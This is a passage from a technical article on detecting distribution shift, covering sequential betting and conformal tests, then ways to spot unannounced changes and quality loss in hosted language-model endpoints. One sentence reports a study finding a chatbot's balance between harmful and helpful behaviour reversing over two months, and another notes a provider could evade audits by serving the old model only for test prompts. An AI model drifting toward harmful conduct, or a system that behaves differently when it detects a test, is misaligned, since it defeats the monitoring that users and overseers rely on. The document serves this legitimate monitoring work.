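Lₜ can be calculated by betting too. A gambler bets against every possible error rate, and Lₜ is the lowest rate the gambler has not yet ruled out. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and Lₜ has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum. It can hold while the data keep drifting, but the bank then needs a different formula for Lₜ, because the betting version assumes a constant average. Labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

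In the main simulation, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate with 1,000 reference cases. With the same margin, a reference error rate of 16% and a tolerance of 5 points, the bank's loan model would have an alarm threshold of 23.5%. The concept drift described earlier raised the error rate to 28%, so it will eventually trigger an alarm. The label shift raised the error rate to 22%. This 6-point increase exceeds the bank's tolerance, but it will almost certainly never trigger an alarm. A larger reference sample would narrow the margin.

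Averaging over all cases since deployment also makes the monitor slow to detect a change. If the loan model runs at 16% for 5,000 cases and then at 28%, the average needs more than 8,300 further cases to pass 23.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. By Lorden's result, the variant's average run length (the mean number of cases before a false alarm) is at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so the bank would have to set δ far lower.

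The tolerance separated harmful from benign shifts in the paper's image experiments. For a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, blur and added zigzag lines were not consistently harmful, but moving the digit within the image was, even though it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye.

### Betting on ranks

Most loan labels arrive too late for this kind of test, but a conformal test martingale can work from the inputs alone. The bank gives each application a score, such as how unsure the model is about it. The conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

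A gambler can bet that the p-values are not uniform, for example by multiplying wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), which is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1 when nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality applies again.

The choice of bet affects what the test can detect. The software library MAPIE offers two options, and its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* compares them. The "jumper" martingale bets on an excess of small p-values and reacts mainly to one-sided changes. The "plug-in" martingale estimates the whole distribution of p-values, so it can react to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

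All these tests gradually lose their ability to detect a shift if they add each new case to the comparison pool. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 old scores, and after a shift every new score is higher than all of them. The first shifted case gets a p-value close to 0. Once 1,000 shifted cases have joined the pool, a new one still ranks above all the old scores but, on average, in the middle of the shifted ones, so its p-value averages 0.25. After 9,000 shifted cases the average is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected without a shift. If the gambler hasn't won enough to trigger an alarm by then, the bank will probably never get one.

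Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal martingales 50 times in each of several simulated scenarios, using scores based on the labels. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with each other. When 100 normal cases came first, only a small fraction of the runs detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The martingales also behaved much the same under slow harmful drift as under slow benign drift. They detected changes consistently only when the changes were large and abrupt.

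### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, tried to keep conformal martingales from raising alarms over shifts that a model can adapt to. Their method needs labels, since it typically scores a case by the size of the prediction error. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this second martingale detects a change, the method stops adding cases to the pool and starts reweighting the ones already there. If applicants with a late payment have become 1.5 times as common, each such applicant in the pool counts 1.5 times as much in the ranking. The weights come from a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones.

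Under a covariate shift with correct weights, the p-values are again evenly distributed and independent, and with an alarm threshold of c, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c. An alarm therefore means that p(y|x) has changed or that the weights are wrong, for instance because the new inputs are unlike anything in the pool. If the input martingale has also raised an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift; otherwise, the likely cause is concept drift.

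The proof needs one more condition, which the first four versions of the paper omitted. A new case may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The condition holds automatically in the covariate-shift setting they use in practice, so the experimental results remain valid.

On medical-expenditure data with a benign covariate shift, the ordinary conformal martingale raised needless alarms and WATCH did not. "Benign" here means that reweighting can account for the shift, and WATCH ignores such shifts even when they raise the error rate. For example, the bank's phone app increased the loan model's error rate from 16% to 19% without changing p(y|x), so WATCH with accurate weights would not raise an alarm.

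For concept drift, the researchers measured the average detection delay on three datasets while limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

Ordinary conformal martingales were as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's weights reduce needless alarms but do not speed up detection. Conformal methods look much better here than in the earlier simulations, probably because the martingales now started with a substantial set of normal cases.

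Much of the gap in the table seems to come from averaging since deployment. When both methods instead aimed for an average run length of 20,000 cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas's variant that starts a new test at every case took 111, 154 and 193 cases, and WATCH took 102, 156 and 143. But that variant's computing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

### Keeping the reference sample fixed

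A simpler way to keep shifted cases out of the pool is to add no new cases at all. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, compare every new score with the same reference sample. But a finite sample never matches its source exactly, so new cases from that source might have an average rank of 0.52 instead of 0.5. A gambler who kept betting on that difference could get rich even though nothing had changed.

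Shaer and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by reducing the payoff of each bet. With 1,000 reference cases, the share of reference scores below any given value is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. The reduction is proportional to this margin, so a bet makes money only when the rank differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. If the reference sample is within the margin, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If the sample has a probability δ of being outside the margin, the overall limit is α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when α and δ are both 5%.

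With small reference samples the tax is crippling. At 20 cases and the same confidence, the margin is 30 points. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid it by working out the exact odds. Three reference scores divide the number line into four gaps. Before any new case arrives, each gap is equally likely to receive it, with probability 1/4. If a case falls into the second gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next case falls there with probability 2/5 and into each of the others with probability 1/5. In general, with n reference cases, the probability that new case t falls into gap j is

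(1 + number of earlier new cases in gap j) / (n + t).

The gambler bets against these odds, which are exact if all cases are independent draws from one source and the bank fixes the scoring rule before looking at the data. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, with no second term. But this probability is an average over all the reference samples the bank might have drawn, so a bank with an unlucky sample may face a higher risk.

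Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial distortions, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. The distortion was at full strength from the first new image. The table gives the number of images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Reference images | Kuang and Xia | Growing pool | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
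| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference cases and simulated data, the advantage over Shaer and colleagues shrank to between 10% and 23% fewer cases.

Tests that bet on high or low ranks also miss symmetric changes. If scores become more spread out around the same centre, as many rise as fall, and the average rank stays at 0.5. In three simulations of such changes, these tests detected almost none of the shifts in 1,000 cases. A version of Kuang and Xia's test that bets on the distance from the middle rank detected nearly every shift, and so did a portfolio that split its money between the two bets.

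An endless stream of new cases can reveal the new distribution completely, but it adds nothing to what the bank knows about the old one. Kuang and Xia prove that this caps the detection rate of every test whose false-alarm limit holds for all distributions. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and shift by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference cases and a 5% false-alarm limit, no such test can detect the shift more than 72% of the time, even if it runs forever. With 100 reference cases, the cap rises above 99.9%.

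Their own test has another weakness when it runs for a long time. It updates its odds with new cases, so each shifted case provides less evidence as more arrive, much as with a growing pool. After a quiet period, the proven limit on the delay includes a term that grows with the square root of that period's length.

### Detecting a shift that comes late

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the problem of the quiet start. It keeps the fixed reference sample and the tax, but divides the initial wealth among an unlimited number of gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds their share in cash until their starting time. Because the shares add up to 1, Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth, unlike in CUSUM, which adds free money.

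Later gamblers get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly. The gambler who starts after 1,000 quiet cases receives about 1/69,000 of the money. In the fraud example, that gambler would need about 93 cases at an error rate of 30% to bring the total to 20, while a single gambler who had been betting from the start would need 661.

Like the method of Shaer and colleagues, this method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α + (1 − α)δ. It assumes that scores are independent and come from a continuous distribution. Its expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a limit on ever raising a false alarm can have a delay that grows more slowly. CUSUM avoids this growth only because it has no such limit, so it will eventually raise false alarms.

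In tests on distorted photographs from the ImageNet collection, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 normal images before the distortion began, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. When only 125 normal images came first, the older methods were faster because their warm-up period kept them from losing money early on. The new method can only detect changes that show up in the score, and the proof covers a single lasting change, not one that comes and goes. No one has compared the method with Kuang and Xia's test, so it is unclear which is better for a bank with a few hundred reference cases.

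### Estimating the errors instead of observing them

When these rank tests use only inputs, an alarm means that the scores have changed, but the model may not be making more mistakes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tried to detect harmful shifts, as Podkopaev and Ramdas did, but without waiting for labels. They trained a second model on old labelled cases to predict the first model's error on a given input.

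Such an error estimator is usually poor. In their experiments on tabular data with simulated shifts, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. So instead of averaging its estimates, the researchers use it to flag cases where the error is probably large. They choose the cut-off on labelled data, so that fewer than 20% of the flagged cases turn out to have small errors. The monitor then tracks the share of flagged cases, using the inequality

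share of large errors now ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged in the reference data,

with extra margins for sampling error. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the reference level plus a tolerance. Another signal that correlates with error, such as disagreement between two models, could take the estimator's place.

In the simulated shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The researchers also trained income classifiers on census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

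The limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm now depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common than in the reference data. The bank cannot check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in about half of their experiments. In the rest, the share of wrongly flagged cases often rose by less than one percentage point.

It can be much larger. Suppose the bank has a model that values homes for mortgages, and the estimator flags all farmhouses, which make up 10% of homes. The model is badly wrong about 85% of farmhouses and 5% of other homes, or 13% of all homes. The wrongly flagged farmhouses are 1.5% of all homes. Then farmhouses rise to 20% of homes, but their prices become more stable. The model is now badly wrong about only 30% of farmhouses and 10% of all homes. The monitor still subtracts the original 1.5% from the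 20% that are flagged and gets 18.5%, so with enough data it raises a false alarm.

The monitor also cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the estimator's flags depend on the inputs alone.

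## Detecting an unannounced change in a hosted language model

So far the bank has run its own models and watched for changes in its applicants. Suppose it now rents a language model to summarise the letters that applicants send. Its software sends each letter to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider serves a particular model, and gets a summary back. The bank writes the instructions and can repeat any request as often as it likes, but it can't see the model's weights, the provider's system prompt or the hardware.

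Providers change all three, and not always on purpose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points to three occasions in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt on the social network X. Its owner, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the endpoint gave answer y to prompt x last week, and Q(y|x) the same probability this week. The bank wants to know whether P = Q. If it sends the same prompts in both weeks, any lasting difference must come from the served system, because the inputs haven't changed. Checking whether the answers are identical doesn't work, because even an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt.

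### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

The endpoint then draws the next token at random. T is the temperature, which the user can often set. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the endpoint takes the token with the highest score.

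Even then, answers can differ because the scores themselves fluctuate. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order can change the result. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Successive requests may also go to different types of processor. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities of the first token of the reply kept fluctuating around their averages. The bank therefore has to compare distributions, as it did with its loan applications.

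### Comparing samples of text

One option is to reduce each answer to a number and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did this in *You've Changed*, using word counts, sentiment scores and other features of made-up reviews, news stories and tweets. They also split each model's output into two halves and compared how predictable the texts were to an older model, GPT-2. The test found no significant difference between the halves for any of the five models.

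They also mixed texts from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor. With 11,000 texts in each collection, the word count detected a 3-point difference in the successor's share in 97% of comparisons, but never a 2-point difference. The drop is probably this sudden because the two collections shared most of their texts, so results with fresh samples would be less clear-cut.

The method can reveal changes that someone reading single answers would miss. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews. They then added a sentence to the system prompt calling the model the "darkest and saddest" language model ever, and an instruction to ignore that sentence. The reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes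 easily, but thousands of texts are a lot to generate for a routine check.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need far fewer because they compare answers token by token. They use MMD, the kernel test described earlier, with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank rejected the loan" match in four of five positions. The kernel gives answers to different prompts a similarity of zero.

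The distance is large when answers from the same week match more often than answers from different weeks, and shuffling again gives the alarm threshold. The kernel is crude because one extra word at the start of an answer can misalign everything after it. Some changes also leave the distance at zero. A kernel that only recognises identical answers would in theory detect every change, but a small sample of 50-token answers may contain no identical pairs, leaving no matches to count.

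In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the position-matching test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5% per test. The changes to the model included lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that make a model's text recognisable. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It could detect fine-tuning, or further training, on computer code even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so the bank's test prompts need not match what the provider has been working on.

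In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the model as Meta had published it, to check whether the provider served the model it claimed to serve. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 did. The Llama 3 8B model served by Perplexity was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint at Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company. An audit cost less than $1 per set of prompts, but the cost adds up if the bank repeats it every hour.

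### Tracking log-probabilities

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. Chauvin and colleagues use these log-probabilities directly. They send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token in reply, and repeat this N times in each period. For each token i that appears in the returned lists, they compute the average log-probability in the first period, āᵢ, and in the second, b̄ᵢ. The statistic is the average gap over all n tokens:

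S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Each reply lists only the top 5 to 20 tokens. If a token is missing from a reply, the method uses the lowest log-probability listed there, since the token's true value can't be higher.

| Token | Average last week | Average this week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| C | −3.0 | −3.4 | 0.4 |

Here S = 0.6/3 = 0.2. Shuffling the replies between the two weeks shows whether this is more than the usual fluctuation.

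The example also shows why using log-probabilities requires fewer replies. Token A's probability has fallen from 61% to 55%. To detect this fall by counting how often A came up, the bank would need more than 1,100 replies from each week for an 80% chance of success with a 5% significance test. Log-probabilities don't have this sampling noise. They fluctuate only slightly because of batching and hardware, so a handful of replies may be enough.

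The drawback of relying on log-probabilities is that many endpoints don't provide them. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. It either fine-tunes the model for 1 to 512 steps, adds random noise to its weights, or sets a share of the weights to zero. They applied it to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed the test prompts with other users' requests to reproduce the effect of batching. Each test used ten replies per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered version.

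Model equality testing was one of the two competing methods. The other compared how often the model correctly answered each of 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. AUROC here measures how well a method's statistic separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | What the user must see | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
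| Multiple-choice test | Short answers | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the methods differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Model equality testing looks worse here than in its own paper, largely because many of the changes are much smaller. When the researchers set weights to zero, model equality testing reached an AUROC of 0.9 only once half of the weights were zero. The multiple-choice test reached it with one weight in 16 set to zero, and log-probability tracking with at most one in 1,024. All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly. LoRA trains a small add-on to the model, and a few steps of it change the weights thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

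The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt every hour. At that rate, a test that needs ten new replies to each prompt would take ten hours to collect them. The same team developed the benchmark and the winning method, and the largest model in the benchmark is small by commercial standards.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers, sending each one "x" every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. Because they ran so many tests, they needed a much stricter rule than the usual 5% level, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

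The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1.

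No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the rule's false-alarm rate in the field and the number of changes it missed are unknown. The researchers had written to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 12-standard-deviation threshold is high, but nobody has proved a limit on its false alarms, and the fluctuations on a busy endpoint may not follow a bell curve. The rule compares one day with the next, so it might never detect a provider moving its traffic to a new model over several weeks.

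Even when an alarm is correct, the bank learns little about what happened and can't tell whether its summaries got worse. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues also count new hardware as a change, since it can affect whether researchers can reproduce their results.

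### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which searches for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Suppose two tokens have the same score, and an update raises the first one's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which the bank would not notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. A reply that used to vary is now almost always the same, and the bank can detect this with a few requests. If the first token had already been 2 points ahead, the reply at this low temperature would have been the same before and after the update.

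In general, let p be the probability of the first token and Δ the change in the gap between the two scores. For a small change, the squared ratio of signal to sampling noise in one reply is

SNR² = Δ² p(1 − p) / T².

As T falls towards 0, an exact tie keeps p(1 − p) at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio goes to 0. The paper proves the same for a full vocabulary and almost any direction of weight change.

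Exact ties are easy to find in practice, though they should be very rare. Scores have limited precision, so two can round to the same number, and batching can change which of two nearly equal scores comes out higher. The bank sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each as a reference.

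If the bank raised an alarm whenever a token appeared in the reference but not in the new replies, or the other way round, it would get many false alarms. With two tied tokens and three new replies, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time by chance. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76% per test. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the reference shares and the new shares, and average it over the prompts. Against a 50/50 reference, three identical replies give 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If nothing has changed, the distance averages 0.25, and the chance that all five prompts reach 0.5 is about 0.1%.

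On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT performed almost as well as log-probability tracking. The $2.20 covers a complete test every hour, with three replies to each of five prompts. At one complete test an hour, log-probability tracking with ten replies would cost about $1.40 a year, so the $0.14 in the earlier table overstates how much cheaper it is.

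B3IT works on more endpoints. With up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, the researchers found at least one border prompt on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints, and a wider search raised this to 78%. They left out expensive and free endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the whole market. They could not use B3IT on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

A separate trial tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more, which happened on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Two more changes may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model, and the other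 five are unexplained.

Eight endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. B3IT's alarm rule may be more sensitive or raise more false alarms, or the endpoints it covered may have changed more often. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because only one of B3IT's eight alarms and none of the earlier 37 were confirmed as changes.

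All of these tests assume that the provider treats test prompts like any others. A one-letter prompt with a one-token reply is easy to recognise, and a dishonest provider could keep the old model running just for those requests. Providers can also block such requests without meaning to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a method whose queries are harder to recognise. The method requires a local copy of the authentic model, so the bank could use it to check a Llama endpoint but not one that serves GPT-4.1.

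## Detecting a loss of quality in a hosted language model

The bank can't tell from a change in the endpoint whether its summaries have got worse, but it can check by sending the model the same tasks at regular intervals and scoring the answers. For example, it could choose 300 old letters, write down the loan amount and purpose stated in each, and count every week how many summaries get both right. This requires labels, but only for old cases and only once. The bank also has to decide what counts as a good answer, and how large a drop in the score it will treat as evidence that quality has fallen.

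### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered two fixed versions of each model, one from March 2023 and one from June, and the study gave both versions the same tasks at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

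| Task | What counted as success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Right answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programming problems | Code passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Opinion survey | The model gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical exam | Right answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches | Exact match with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

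GPT-3.5 moved the other way on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The programming score fell because of formatting. The June version surrounded its code with the marks that chat windows use to display code, and the website that ran the tests rejected them. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. The same answers showed a drop of 42 percentage points before this cleanup and a rise of 18 after it. Formatting also helps explain the low March score on the Wikipedia questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the software that ran the searches couldn't read its reply.

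In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against interpreting such results as a loss of ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which the provider keeps adjusting through cheaper fine-tuning. A model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the prime-number test. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing, because neither carried out the divisions needed to check a number.

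The 84.0% and 51.1% in the table come from a revised version of the study, which includes 500 composites. The gap is still large, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the objection, because the two sets of composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that a model couldn't find the answer from the last digit. Only about one in 20 composites in that range is that difficult. The revised study drew its composites at random, and the March version correctly classified easy ones such as 16,450. It could therefore do well on this set even if it answered "prime" whenever it found no obvious factor.

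The June version did do worse on that prompt. It did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. This doesn't show that it had lost the ability to reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can break an application as badly as a loss of capability would, and the bank's software may be vulnerable because it sends a fixed prompt and expects a fixed format. The remedies differ, however, because a new prompt may restore the old behaviour, whereas a lost capability requires another model. The bank should therefore keep the raw answers and score format and content separately.

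An average can also hide changes that offset each other. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% may have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

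Chen and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey varied by chance. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8% of its answers differed, compared with 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than between two runs of the same version.

Later studies have measured other kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the paper, none of the earlier drift studies it reviews, including the one by Chen and colleagues, states the smallest change it could have detected.

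### How many tasks a tracker needs

The company Marginlab runs a public tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's report on its 2025 bugs prompted the project, and Marginlab has no ties to the model developers. Every day the tracker tests the latest release of Claude Code on a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the public part of that set has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

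The tracker uses 50 tasks a day. Suppose Claude Code normally passes 58% of them, or 29. If each task is an independent draw, the standard error of the daily pass rate is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 7.0 points.

One day the tool passes 25 of 50 tasks, and the pass rate drops 8 points to 50%. A result at least that low happens by chance about one day in six, so the drop is no evidence that anything has changed.

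Marginlab also reports weekly and monthly results. In late January 2026, its tracker showed a drop of about 4 points over a month and marked it as statistically significant. Suppose the pass rate fell from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. If the old rate is exact, the standard error is 1.9 points and the drop is 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. But the old rate is an estimate too. If it also comes from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

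*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds the tracker later used: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The 50-run threshold matches a calculation that treats a normal pass rate near 58% as exact. The other two are slightly lower than even that calculation gives. The table shows what each number of runs can detect at a normal pass rate of 58%.

| Runs on each side | Threshold if the old rate is exact | Threshold if the old rate is also an estimate | Drop detected 80% of the time |
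|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7 points | 19.3 points | 28 points |
| 350 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 10 points |
| 1,400 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 5 points |
| 4,300 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 3 points |

The last column uses the stricter threshold. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, a detection rate of 80% at a 5% significance level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs on each side. For a fall from 58% to 55%, n is about 4,300. At 50 runs a day, the tracker would need 86 days before the change and 86 days after it. The daily test is almost useless for such a drop. Even with the more lenient threshold, it would raise an alarm on about 8% of days after the drop, compared with 3% before it. Checking every day also produces the accumulation of false alarms described earlier.

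The bank can reduce the noise by repeating the same tasks. Suppose that out of every 100 tasks, the model always solves 40, never solves 24, and solves each of the other 36 half the time. The average pass rate is again 58%, but only the 36 uncertain tasks contribute to the noise. With 50 tasks in these proportions, the standard error of a daily score falls from 7.0 to 4.2 points, and detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,600 runs on each side instead of 4,300. Tasks that the model never solves can't reveal a decline, so the bank could replace them with easier ones. However, the result applies only to the repeated tasks, and the model could get worse at other kinds of work without the bank detecting it.

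The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so it underestimates the noise if an overloaded server makes many tasks time out on the same afternoon. Other measurements can help explain a drop. Marginlab's tracker records running time and the number of tool calls, the steps in which the model opens a file or runs a program. If the pass rate falls while the number of tool calls rises, the model may be struggling with tasks it used to solve directly.

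### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's two reports describe these difficulties from inside the company. The routing error described earlier began on 5 August 2025, when some Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. Users began to complain at about that time, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month, when the complaints grew more frequent and persisted.

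By then the other two bugs had appeared. The setting that caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code dates from 25 August, and the compiler fault appeared at about the same time. The load balancing change followed on 29 August, and the routing error peaked on 31 August.

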